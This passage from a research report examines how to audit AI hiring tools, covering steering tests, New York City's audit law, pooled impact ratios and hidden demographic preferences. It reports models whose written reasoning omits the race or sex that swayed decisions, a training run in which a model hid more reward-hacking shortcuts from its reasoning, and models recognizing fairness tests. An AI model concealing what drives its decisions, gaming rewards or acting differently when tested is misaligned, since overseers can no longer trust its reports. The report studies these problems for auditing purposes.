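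The paper next checks whether steering disturbs the model's handling of other information. If shifting the gender signal also changed how the model read an applicant's credit history, the slope would mix the two effects. To test this, Cyberey and colleagues used the first-order Sobol' index, the share of the variation in a model's output that one input accounts for by itself:

$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathrm{E}[y \mid x_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}.$$

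The numerator measures how much the average output $y$ varies as the input $x_i$ changes, and the denominator is the output's total variance. For Llama, credit history had an index of 0.33 before any change, 0.34 with steering and 0.37 with names added. Across the five most important inputs for each model, steering never changed an index by more than 0.01, while adding names changed one by 0.07.

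So steering seems to leave the listed inputs alone, at least on average. But the index can't detect an overlap between gender and something that isn't on the list, such as how confident a person sounds. It also assumes that the inputs are independent, and the researchers note that some are correlated.

Neither check addresses Saul-7B's courtroom result. The name test covered only gender and credit, so the paper's most striking number has no similar confirmation.

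### A version for hiring

In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) applied steering vectors to résumés, using a modified version of a hiring test by Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks. They looked for a direction that represents expertise, rather than sex or race. To find it, they took a model's average activations for sentences like "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracted its average for sentences by self-described beginners. A candidate's expertise score is how far the model's activations point in that direction.

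The researchers then gave the models 111 résumés for an IT job, with names that signaled sex and race, and asked whether to hire each person. The expertise direction affected some of these decisions. Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, hired 49.6% of candidates normally, 74.6% when the researchers added the direction and 24.8% when they subtracted it. Hiring rates didn't differ significantly between demographic groups, but expertise scores did. Fuentes and Mueller conclude that output tests are necessary but may not be sufficient.

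A small internal difference could start to affect decisions when the vendor changes its prompt or when more candidates are close to the cutoff. This is the best answer to someone who judges tools by their results and asks who was harmed if equally qualified candidates got the same decisions. Fuentes and Mueller suggest that hostile prompts or further training could similarly bring out hidden biases, but they didn't test this. With only 111 résumés, the test could also have missed a small gap in hiring rates.

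A lower expertise score isn't always a disadvantage. The candidates Llama 3 8B rejected often had higher expertise scores than those it accepted. Fuentes and Mueller therefore built a second vector from résumés that did or didn't match the job. This vector separated accepted from rejected candidates much better, and subtracting it cut Llama's hiring rate from 95.3% to 2.7%. An auditor using only the first vector could easily have misread who was at risk.

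### Choosing a tolerance

To use sensitivity scores, a regulator would need a value for the tolerance $\varepsilon$, which Cyberey and colleagues define but do not set. The four-fifths rule is a poor source for that value because the gap it allows depends on the selection rate. If a tool advances 40% of men, the rule tolerates a rate of 32% for women, a gap of 8 points. If the tool advances 10% of men, the rule tolerates a gap of only 2 points. The rule also concerns unequal results, while a sensitivity score is meant to show whether the model uses the attribute at all. Nobody has set an acceptable level of such use, so the tolerance should mainly allow for measurement error.

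An auditor could estimate the error by shifting the same applications by the same distance in random directions. If those shifts produce slopes of up to 1.5 points, for example, a gender slope of 1 point is weak evidence of an effect, while a slope of 5 points probably reflects a real one.

The choice of vector would still affect which models pass. With a tolerance of 3 points in the credit test, Llama would fail with both vectors and Ministral would pass with both, but Fin-Llama3 would fail with the first and pass with the second. A vendor that could choose its own vector might try several and submit one that its model passed with. A rule would have to fix the source texts, the scale and the method for choosing a layer before the audit, or require the model to pass with several vectors.

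Like an impact ratio, an average slope can hide opposite effects in different occupations, so auditors should report slopes for each type of job.

### Reading the evidence

A human or AI auditor also has to turn these measurements into a report, and may not use them well. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) tested this with an AI auditor that wrote reports on 60 passages of AI policy. Yoo gave the auditor different kinds of evidence about each passage, including measurements from inside another model that had read it. Human reviewers scored the reports from 1 to 5.

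When the auditor had internal measurements instead of notes and selected quotations from the passage, its reports cited more than twice as much evidence, but their score for tying claims to the text fell from 4.52 to 3.25. When it had both, the score was 4.50 and the reports were slightly more useful than with the notes and quotations alone, although they still misused some of the internal evidence.

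Yoo also gave the auditor internal measurements that belonged to a different passage. In 39 of the 60 cases, the auditor was largely correct about the policy but badly misused this irrelevant evidence, and it warned that the evidence was weak in only 3 of those 39 reports. The auditor was a small model and the task was very different from hiring, so a human expert might do much better. A regulator could easily test this by occasionally giving an auditor the activations from the wrong applicant's file and seeing whether the report changes.

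## Did New York's audits fail for lack of access?

New York City's Local Law 144, which has required hiring audits since July 2023, is the best test so far of how such audits work in practice. The audits have worked badly, mostly because of problems that access to model internals would not have fixed. Most employers published no audit, the city seldom checked, and auditors often lacked basic facts such as applicants' race. The required counting method also hid gaps that ordinary hiring records can reveal.

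### Few employers published an audit

In autumn 2023, Wright, Muenster and colleagues asked 155 Cornell students to search for audits as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report, 13 had posted a notice telling applicants about the tool, and 11 had posted both.

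Wright and colleagues don't conclude that the roughly 95% of these employers with no published audit broke the law, because each employer decides for itself whether it gives a tool's output enough weight for the law to apply. An employer with no published audit might use no hiring tool, give its tool's output little weight, still be looking for an auditor, or be ignoring the law. Outsiders can't tell which, and Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". When they contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them.

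The search had some limitations. The sample leaned towards companies that hire Cornell graduates, and the students didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers send after someone applies. But a longer search had similar results. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits through November 2024 and found them for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

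Some of the missing audits exist. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Withholding an audit can make financial sense. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, while a published impact ratio below 0.8 could help someone win a much larger discrimination case. The audits that employers publish therefore probably look better than the rest. Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the reports the students found were below 0.8, yet auditors said in interviews that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would score below that.

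Access to a model's internals can't improve an audit that nobody conducts or publishes. Requiring it could make this problem worse, because a more expensive and intrusive audit gives employers another reason to decide that the law doesn't cover them. A city that wanted such audits would first need a firmer definition of a covered tool, such as Colorado's presumption that a score matters if the employer looked at it.

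### The city rarely checked

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) relies mainly on complaints to enforce the law. But applicants can't complain about a missing audit unless they know the employer uses an automated hiring tool, and an employer that skips the audit may well skip the notice that would tell them.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work up to June 2025 and called its enforcement ineffective. State auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt, whose firm conducts audits under the law, report that one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of the violation.

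The Comptroller's office also rechecked the department's review of 32 companies that had published audits. The department had found one problem, while the Comptroller's office found at least 17 potential violations involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and how companies posted the results. DLA Piper adds that the department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. A careful reader can find most problems like these in an audit's paperwork, without access to the model.

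The department agreed to adopt ten of the state's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and to use interviews, demonstrations of tools and system documentation in its investigations. It declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all of the potential violations the state had found. It said there was no evidence of widespread noncompliance, but employers decide for themselves whether they are covered and the department has seldom looked for violations, so the lack of evidence is weak reassurance.

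The department has become more aggressive since then. Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes the department's larger budget, additional staff and new Research and Analytics Division, and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasizes enforcing existing laws.

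It is still unclear how much of this effort will go into hiring audits. WilmerHale lists AI, pricing and subscriptions as the department's main areas of scrutiny. An early campaign for job seekers targeted predatory practices by employment agencies rather than hiring audits. In February, DCWP (2026) inspected agencies and sent compliance notices to more than 270 of them.

### What vendors kept from auditors

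Some auditors complained about access. In the second half of 2023, Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people who conducted audits under the law or worked on related services (*Auditing Work*, 2024). The law puts its duties on employers, but vendors often hold the records. One auditor called vendors one of the biggest obstacles to compliance and described having to be "kind of aggressive" with them. Two others said non-disclosure agreements between employers and vendors had kept them from data they needed. Vendors worried about exposing proprietary systems or sensitive personal information, and often let auditors see only limited data through a controlled interface.

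These disputes were mainly about the data needed to calculate impact ratios, which is the most basic level of access. They are good evidence that auditors need some legal right of access, since many vendors won't cooperate voluntarily. But auditors who struggle to get records of past decisions would benefit from a right to those records long before they would benefit from a right to the model's activations.

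Auditors also had a lot of freedom in how they used the data they did get. One said a dishonest auditor could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Some auditors guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, although the city forbids this. One client had no data on sex, so it assumed half its applicants were men and half were women, as in the general population.

The interviews can't show how common any of this was. Groves and colleagues sent 42 invitations, and some auditors with published work declined to take part. Several participants also sell consulting services, so they have an interest in describing the legal minimum as inadequate.

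### Missing applicants and random scores

Gerchick and colleagues collected 44 reports containing 116 audits. In 83% of the audits, race or sex was unknown for at least some applicants, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest.

To see why this matters, suppose that 150 of 300 men and 90 of 200 women pass a screening. The rates are 0.50 and 0.45, so the women's impact ratio is 0.90. Another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If $n$ is the number of known women, $s$ is the number of them who passed, and $x$ is the number of unknown applicants, then the women's true selection rate could be anywhere in the range

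$$\frac{s}{n+x} \;\le\; \text{rate} \;\le\; \frac{s+x}{n+x}.$$

If the 50 applicants of unknown sex were all women, the women's pass rate would be between 90/250, or 0.36, if they all failed and 140/250, or 0.56, if they all passed. Dividing by the men's rate of 0.50 gives an impact ratio between 0.72 and 1.12. The published ratio of 0.90 is therefore compatible with a violation of the four-fifths rule and also with women passing at a higher rate than men.

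Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants were unknown. Most of the published ratios were above 0.8, but 70% could have been below it. They also tried the milder assumption that the unknown applicants have the same mix of groups as the known ones. In the example, 40% of the known applicants are women, so 20 of the 50 unknown applicants would be too. Even if all 20 failed, the ratio would be 0.82. Under this assumption, the share of ratios that could fall below 0.8 drops to 28%.

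The bounds show that many reassuring ratios are much less certain than they look, but neither figure estimates how many tools are biased. The first figure is calculated as if every unknown applicant belonged to whichever group is being measured, which can't be true of all the groups at once. Small groups also push the figure up, because if an audit includes only a handful of Native American applicants, a few unknown ones can move their ratio to almost any value.

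Auditors could narrow these ranges by publishing the selection rate for applicants of unknown race or sex, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend. Internal access would help less. An auditor might be able to read a guess about an applicant's sex from a model's activations, but that guess could be wrong.

In 16% of the reports, the auditors used test data instead of historical data. Some of these audits used randomly generated scores, which provide no information about the hiring tool. In another case, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate. Auditors could avoid these problems by running real résumés through the tool, as Warden AI did for Greenhouse. They would need to be able to query the tool, but wouldn't need access to its internals.

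### What the ratios leave out

Just over half of the audits (53%) reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This figure counts audits, whereas the students' 9 in 386 counts individual ratios. A full audit can list 23 ratios (two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and fourteen for combinations), so a large share of audits can have at least one low ratio even if few ratios are low overall. The two studies also cover different periods.

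Some of the low ratios are probably due to chance. The auditor compares every group with the one that did best, and when several groups are small, one of them will often do unusually well or badly by luck. Gerchick and colleagues found no low ratios in results broken down only by sex. Of the results by race, or by race and sex combined, that included a low ratio, 41% had a nonwhite group selected at less than four-fifths of the white rate. The others showed no clear pattern.

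The required measure can also miss gaps that affect who gets interviewed. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, which gives a ratio of 1.00 under New York's rule for scoring tools. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 15 of them are men, the women's ratio at that cutoff is 0.33. An auditor who knows the cutoff can calculate the second ratio from the same list of scores.

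### How pooling hides a gap

When auditors combine data from different jobs, gaps in opposite directions can cancel out, as in the earlier example of warehouse and office jobs. Pooling can also hide a gap that always hurts the same group. Suppose nine of ten equally popular jobs select half of each group, and the tenth selects half of group A but only 30% of group B. Group B's ratio is then 0.60 in the tenth job but 0.96 overall.

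Pooling jobs can also show a disparity when each job accepts men and women at the same rate. Suppose one job accepts 60% of both men and women, and another accepts 20% of both. If 80 of 100 men apply for the first job, 80 of 100 women apply for the second, and the rest apply for the other job, then 52 men and 28 women are accepted. The pooled ratio of women's acceptance rate to men's is 0.54.

People who read New York's audits often can't check for any of this. In 62% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues couldn't tell which job the tool was used for. They also found identical numbers in reports from different companies, and thought JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had probably all posted results from some of the same analyses of tools from the vendor HireVue. The law allows employers to share data this way, but an applicant to one of those companies learns little about how that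 company hires.

### Four million real applications

The best evidence that pooling hides gaps in practice comes from pymetrics, a vendor that screened applicants with online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) is the Stanford study that found adverse impact in about one position in ten. It uses pymetrics' records of 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The vendor trained its models on how an employer's current staff played the games, and recommended applicants whom a model scored above 0.5.

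With all the applications pooled, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio for Black applicants was therefore 0.90, well above the benchmark.

Bommasani and colleagues then looked at each position separately. They counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant, and they adjusted for having tested hundreds of positions.

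| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled impact ratio | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with enough data to test | 772 | 883 |
| Share of those positions with adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Same share without the adjustment | 17.6% | 8.5% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to affected positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |

In the affected positions, about 11,500 more applications from Black candidates and 29,300 more from Asian candidates would have passed if these groups had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group. Only 0.5% of positions had adverse impact against white applicants, so pooling seems to have hidden these gaps more by diluting them than by cancelling them.

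The true numbers could be higher, because about 60% of applicants hadn't stated their race and many positions had too little data to test. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted, but this isn't certain, because people who state their race may differ from those who don't.

The results may not carry over to tools that read résumés with a language model, because the pymetrics models were much simpler and scored applicants on games. The researchers also couldn't measure how well the scores predicted job performance, so they can't say whether any employer acted illegally. They didn't know how each employer used the recommendations, although they think a rejection by the tool usually ended an application.

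Pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before anyone used it. In an earlier study that the company funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and found that training had constrained them to avoid adverse impact. Those seven were a small share of the company's several hundred models, so the two studies don't contradict each other. But the gaps were found only when someone counted what happened to real applicants, and even a deep inspection before launch can't replace that count.

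The same records showed a problem that no audit of a single employer would find. Among people who applied for ten positions, pymetrics rejected 4% from all ten, which is more than independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues checked an experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large companies. By contrast, the number of applicants whom everyone rejected there was about what independent decisions would produce. The pymetrics pattern might recur if many vendors build hiring tools on the same general-purpose model. To detect it, a regulator would need records that follow the same applicant across employers.

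Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors calculate impact ratios for each position, and note that New York's guidance appears to call for merging data across positions. To do this, an auditor who already has the records needs only to know which job each person applied for. Separating the data by position makes the samples smaller and the ratios noisier, so auditors would also have to report whether each gap is statistically significant.

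### What internal access would have changed

Sorted by cause, the failures mostly call for simpler remedies than internal access.

| Cause | What would have fixed it | Would model internals have helped? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | A definition that doesn't depend on the employer's own account of how it uses the tool | No |
| Enforcement | Regular checks and a public register of audits | No |
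| Data | A right to the vendor's records, better demographic data, and real résumés for testing | Very little |
| Metric | Separate results for each job, at the cutoff the employer uses | No |
| Access to the model | The prompt, the code and permission to run paired tests | Possibly, to explain a gap or find a hidden factor |

Gerchick and colleagues recommend wider access, and suggest that lawmakers consider letting auditors run any test on a model without seeing its weights. They reasonably argue that auditors could then examine separate parts of a system. But most of the faults they documented came from missing or pooled data and badly chosen measures, and an auditor with full access to the weights could have repeated them.

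Internal access might have helped most with the audits that reported a low ratio. An employer that saw a ratio of 0.70 for Black women could have investigated whether the model was reacting to something in their résumés or whether the applicants differed in experience. Paired tests and a review of the vendor's prompt would have been easier first steps, and the employer could have examined the internals if the cause was still unclear. However, the law didn't require the employer to look for the cause, or to change anything once it found it.

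The city's experience is much weaker evidence on whether internal access can find suppressed decision factors, because the required audits never looked for any.

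## Can output tests miss a factor the model uses?

Yes, output tests have missed models' use of race and sex, the two attributes auditors are most likely to test. A test can miss a factor because its conditions are too unlike real use, because the auditor trusts the model's stated reasoning, or because the model detects the test and shows less bias. There is good evidence that unrealistic conditions and incomplete stated reasoning can hide bias in hiring, but the evidence that models show less bias when they detect a test is much weaker.

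### What changed when the prompt named an employer

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) began with an ordinary paired test of four open models and commercial ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Karvonen and Marks added names and pronouns that signaled a Black or white man or woman to 111 real résumés from information technology, then asked the models whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt also included one of four instructions against bias. In this simple test the instructions seemed to work, and the gaps between groups were about 2 points or less.

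Karvonen and Marks then made the prompt more realistic by adding the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, the three commercial models recommended interviews for Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than for white candidates with the same résumé. The gap for Mistral Small, an open model, rose from 2 points to 11. The models also favored women over men, usually by a smaller margin. The largest gap was 12 points averaged over the four anti-bias instructions and 15 points with a single instruction.

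The racial gap disappeared when the commercial models had to write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An auditor who tested the tool with the reasoning step but without the employer's instruction to be selective would have found no racial gap.

All the gaps favored Black and female candidates, even though one of the instructions prohibited favoring historically disadvantaged groups. Title VII also prohibits this kind of preference. Karvonen and Marks wondered whether Meta's language about diversity caused the gaps, but they stayed about the same size when it was deleted. The wording did matter in the small models that Kitahara and Yamaguchi tested. With inclusive job postings, those models gave white candidates an average of 7.16 out of 10 and every other group at least 8.26. *Measuring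 Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) also found that some models favored Black and female candidates in certain occupations, such as software engineering.

A simpler test of Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the commercial models, allows a rough comparison. Gao and colleagues gave the model the employer's name, the job title and the location, but no description of the company's culture, and it favored Black names by only 0.37 points. Karvonen and Marks tested a preview version with Meta's description and found a gap of at least 6 points. The two studies also used different résumés, so the description may not account for the whole difference.

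The extra details may have had such a large effect partly because they made the models more selective. In the simple test, the open models accepted between 86% and 95% of candidates, which left few résumés close enough to rejection for a name to matter. In the realistic test, Mistral accepted only 40%. Suppose a model in effect scores each résumé and adds 2 points for a Black name. The name changes the decision only for résumés less than 2 points below the cutoff. If 2% of résumés are in that range, the gap in acceptance rates is 2 percentage points. If a stricter cutoff puts 11% in that range, the same preference produces a gap of 11 percentage points.

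Karvonen and Marks didn't test this explanation, and it is probably incomplete, because Gemma-3 27B also developed a gap while still accepting 83% of candidates. But the explanation gives auditors another reason to test a tool at the cutoff the employer uses.

Karvonen and Marks removed the names from résumés and added a line saying that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni technology network. The open models favored candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. A vendor could not have prevented this by deleting names before the model read the résumés.

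### Removing race and sex from the activations

A college can signal prestige or location as well as race, so the college test alone can't show which of these the models responded to. Karvonen and Marks got further by changing the activations of the four open models:

1. They ran each model on short, artificial decision scenarios whose subjects differed in race or sex, and averaged the activations for each group at every layer.
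2. They subtracted one group's average from the other's. They then divided each number in the result by how much that activation normally varies, so that the most variable ones wouldn't dominate, and scaled the result to length 1. Call this direction $u$.
3. They measured how far each group's average lies along $u$ and took the midpoint, $b$.
4. As the model read a résumé, they replaced its activations $v$ at every layer and every word with

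$$v' = v - (v\cdot u - b)\,u.$$

They did this for race and sex together. Their edit puts every applicant at the same neutral point, whereas Cyberey and colleagues move an applicant along such a direction to see whether the decision changes.

For example, suppose $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $b = 1.5$. A résumé with a Black name produces the activations $(2, 1)$, which lie 2.0 along $u$, and the same résumé with a white name produces $(1.4, 0.2)$, which lie 1.0 along $u$. The edit moves the first back by 0.5 and the second forward by 0.5, so both become $(1.7, 0.6)$. The rest of the model then receives identical numbers and can't treat the two candidates differently. In a real model, the two sets of activations also differ in other ways, so some difference in treatment can remain.

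The gaps fell to less than 1 point in most of the realistic tests and to less than 2.5 in all of them. The edit also reduced the preference for candidates from historically Black colleges, although Karvonen and Marks had built the race direction from scenarios that didn't involve colleges. This is fairly good evidence that the models had treated the college as a sign of race. It would have been hard to show this with an output test, because any two colleges differ in more than one way.

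The edit had side effects. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by less than half a point for Mistral and Gemma-2, but by 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B. A cruder edit, which set the signal to zero instead of the midpoint, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. In the realistic test, the midpoint edit also raised Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting bias. But this rise is larger than any of the average gaps they were correcting, so the edit probably changed something else about how the model judged candidates.

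The researchers also explored whether internals could give early warning of bias by searching models that looked fair in the simple test for internal features that were related to race or sex and influenced the answer. Models with more of these features tended to develop larger gaps in the realistic test. However, the researchers had only a few models and many ways to run the analysis, and they got inconsistent results when they tried to predict which anti-bias instructions would fail.

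Output tests found this bias, so an auditor with the right prompt could have found it without internal access. Model internals helped to explain and reduce it. The edit is more useful for repair than for detection, because an employer that learns of a 9-point gap still has to remove it, and the anti-bias instructions had failed to. But the edit requires access to the activations, so for a closed commercial model, only the provider could make it or let someone else make it.

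### Five newer models with no clear gap

In *FairFund-Bench*, a study of charitable aid by Lukk (2026), 14 models favored ethnic minorities when rating requests for help one at a time but penalized some minority groups when ranking requests side by side. Following up in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage and found almost no sign of it. They sent 40,726 requests to five newer models. Two of these, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5, have publicly downloadable weights, and the other three (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro) are closed.

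For the hiring test, Vohra and Ravikiran put each of 12 fictional résumés under 40 names. The models rated each application from 1 to 5, decided whether to shortlist it, and ranked applications in sets of four. The researchers planned 36 comparisons, covering four groups, three kinds of decision and three ways of asking. None was significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

In the hiring test, the models shortlisted 56% of applications, and the rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 points, or about one decision out of the 600 for each group. The test could probably have detected a gap of half a point, so a small sample doesn't explain why it found no gap close to the 12 points in the earlier study.

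The two studies don't simply conflict, though, because they tested different things.

| | Karvonen and Marks | Vohra and Ravikiran |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | Eight, from 2025 or earlier | Five newer ones |
| Résumés | 111 real ones, all in IT | 12 fictional ones |
| Prompt | With and without company details and selectivity | A few plain sentences |
| Signs of race and sex | Names and pronouns, or colleges | Names only |
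| Written reasoning | Tested with and without | Switched off in most tests |
| Hiring result | Little gap in simple tests, up to 12 points in realistic ones | No significant gap |

Vohra and Ravikiran's results agree with Karvonen and Marks's where the two studies overlap. Vohra and Ravikiran's prompt asked for a decision on "an application under review" and included no employer, culture description or instruction to be selective. This resembles the simple test in which the older models also looked fair. The newer models may also be fairer in realistic conditions, which Vohra and Ravikiran didn't test. Gao and colleagues found that Claude 3 Haiku favored women by 5.8 points, while the more recent GPT-5.4-mini had no detectable gap by sex or race. Running Vohra and Ravikiran's five models on Karvonen and Marks's prompts would help settle the question.

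The small number of résumés also matters. The name hardly affected any shortlisting decision, possibly because few of the 12 résumés were close to the cutoff. Ratings can detect a weaker preference, and the models rated résumés with Black names an average of 0.047 points higher on the five-point scale. The earlier study found a difference in the same direction, but this one wasn't statistically significant after the correction. It also nearly disappeared for two models when Vohra and Ravikiran reran the test with reasoning switched on.

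Their study also shows how easily an output test can find a bias that isn't there. In one rerun with reworded instructions, Black names seemed to lower ratings by 0.32 points. The cause was a scheduling error that had put Black names on weaker applications, and the effect disappeared once both groups had the same applications. In the rankings, candidates also gained about a tenth of a place from being listed first. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) deals with this by running every two-candidate comparison twice, once in each order.

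A clean result on a name test doesn't show that a model will select real applicants from different racial groups at equal rates. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) ran nine general-purpose models on about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs, after removing names and other personal details. They counted candidates as selected if they scored at or above the model's median. The lowest impact ratio for any racial group ranged from 0.64 to 0.81 across models. GPT-4o selected 76.6% of Asian candidates, 68.5% of white candidates and 65.9% of Black candidates. Yet in Karvonen and Marks's realistic test, GPT-4o had favored Black candidates over white ones with identical résumés.

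Both results can be true, because real candidates differ in experience and education as well as race. Anzenberg and colleagues had an interest in the outcome, because they work for the hiring vendor Eightfold and were comparing these models with its product, which did better. Their data also can't show whether the general-purpose models were using a proxy for race or responding to real differences in qualifications.

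### What the written reasons leave out

If a model's stated reasoning were reliable, reading it would be an easy way to find what drove a decision. Karvonen and Marks searched the commercial models' reasoning for any mention of race or sex, looking only at tests where those models had shown a significant gap. They used keywords and also had GPT-4o read the text. Neither method found a case in which a model gave race or sex as part of its justification.

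The researchers then looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained to reason before answering. In one test, it recommended interviews for Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 résumés, its decision changed when the researchers changed the candidate's apparent race or sex, but its reasoning never acknowledged either. Some of those decisions may have changed by chance, in which case there was no influence to acknowledge. But chance would have favored each group about equally, so it can't explain a gap that large.

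In one example of this omission, the model read the same résumé, from someone with a long career in government and military IT, under the names Tamika Williams and Todd Baker. For Williams, it noted the lack of private-sector experience and the unpolished format, but decided that the technical skills would transfer and recommended an interview. For Baker, it listed many of the same strengths and the same two concerns, but decided that the concerns outweighed the strengths and recommended rejection. Each explanation sounds reasonable by itself, so a recruiter who saw only Baker's would have no reason to suspect that the name mattered.

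An auditor can still learn something by comparing a model's stated reasoning for the two candidates. If the model treats military experience as a minor concern for one and a reason to reject the other, that inconsistency is a clue. But the comparison requires a paired test, which already shows that the decision changed. Arcuschin and colleagues likewise used changed decisions to show that a factor mattered, and checked the stated reasoning only to see whether it cited that factor.

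Karvonen and Marks suggest that a model's written reasoning may be more reliable on hard problems, where the model needs the written steps to reach an answer. It doesn't need them to screen a résumé, so it can settle on an answer first and then produce a plausible justification. They also found a hint that the missing information was present inside the models. When a model reasoned in writing, traces of race and sex were easier to find by working backward from its later layers than from its final output. This is weak evidence because it came from the same exploratory analysis as the early-warning test.

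Training can make the problem worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes a small training run, separate from any production model, that put pressure on what a model wrote in its reasoning. The report looks at reward hacking, which means getting a good grade through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. According to figures from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with such shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning during training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

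If those signs track the real number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, it took 126 at the end, and the number it didn't mention in its reasoning rose from about 11 to about 46. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the model to leave more shortcuts unmentioned.

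The run didn't involve hiring, and it doesn't explain why Karvonen and Marks's models didn't mention race and sex. But if a provider penalized a model for mentioning race in its reasoning, the model could plausibly respond similarly, by no longer mentioning race but keeping the preference. An auditor who plans to use stated reasoning as evidence should therefore ask the provider whether training ever rewarded or penalized the content of that reasoning.

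### Recognizing a test

A model might also pass a test because it can tell what the test is for. To check whether models can tell, Vohra and Ravikiran opened a new session, showed each model a request it had already answered, and asked what the request was for. Some requests were obvious tests, in which the model had to rank four copies of one résumé under names from four racial groups. The models identified these as tests of fairness or demographic bias every time when they chose from a list of possible purposes, and 89% of the time when they answered in their own words.

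Other requests disguised the comparison. Each set contained four résumés of different quality, each with a name from a different group. Across many sets, every group had the strongest résumé equally often and appeared equally often in each position on the list. The auditor can therefore find a preference by comparing the groups' average ranks, even though no single set looks like a comparison of names.

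How often the models recognized these disguised tests depended almost entirely on how they were asked. They chose the fairness test 70% of the time when given a list of purposes, but described only 2% of the requests that way in their own words. The list probably suggested the answer, because the models also chose the fairness test for 74% of similar sets in which all four names came from the same group and there was no racial comparison to recognize. Some models chose it for almost any request. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it for 96% of single applications, compared with 10% for Claude Sonnet 5.

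The true rate is probably closer to 2% than to 70%. It could be somewhat higher, since a model may not mention everything it could have recognized, and Vohra and Ravikiran scored the answers with a keyword rule that nobody had independently checked. Both questions also came after the decision, so neither can show that recognizing a test changed it.

Lukk's results are the best evidence here that output tests might miss a factor the model uses. Lukk asked models to divide $10,000 among people requesting help. When the requests were identical except for the names, the models usually split the money equally, and the average racial gap was $36. When each person described a different problem, which disguised the test, the gap was $121. One would expect this difference if models suppress a preference when they recognize a test.

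But an equal split is also the obvious answer to identical requests. Vohra and Ravikiran's models gave tied rankings every time to résumés that were identical or differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood. These ties don't show that the models were hiding a racial preference. Requests that differ leave more room for judgment, so even a model that didn't notice it was being tested might show a larger gap on them.

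The disguised hiring test should have revealed a hidden preference if the models had one, but it didn't reveal any. After the researchers expanded it to 750 sets, the average ranks of Black and white names differed by less than a hundredth of a place, and the data ruled out a penalty for Black names of more than about a twentieth of a place. These five models seem to have had little hidden preference, at least when ranking candidates by name in a plain prompt. Output tests alone would still be a weak defense if a developer or a model deliberately deceived auditors.

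Auditors can also make a paired test much harder to recognize by submitting the two versions separately, which suits tools that score one application at a time. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked the models an open question about single applications, the models never described one as a fairness test.

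## Do internal measurements show what drove a decision?

Internal measurements alone usually don't show what drove a decision. They can show that a model represents an applicant's sex or race, but almost any large language model does. To find out whether that information changed a decision, an auditor has to alter it inside the model, and such experiments can go wrong in several ways. There is also little evidence so far that auditors find hidden behavior better with access to internals than with good output-only tools.

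### Represented or used?

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something about the input, such as the applicant's sex, from a model's activations. If a probe is right 95% of the time on new applications, the model almost certainly represents the applicant's sex, but it may not use that information to decide.

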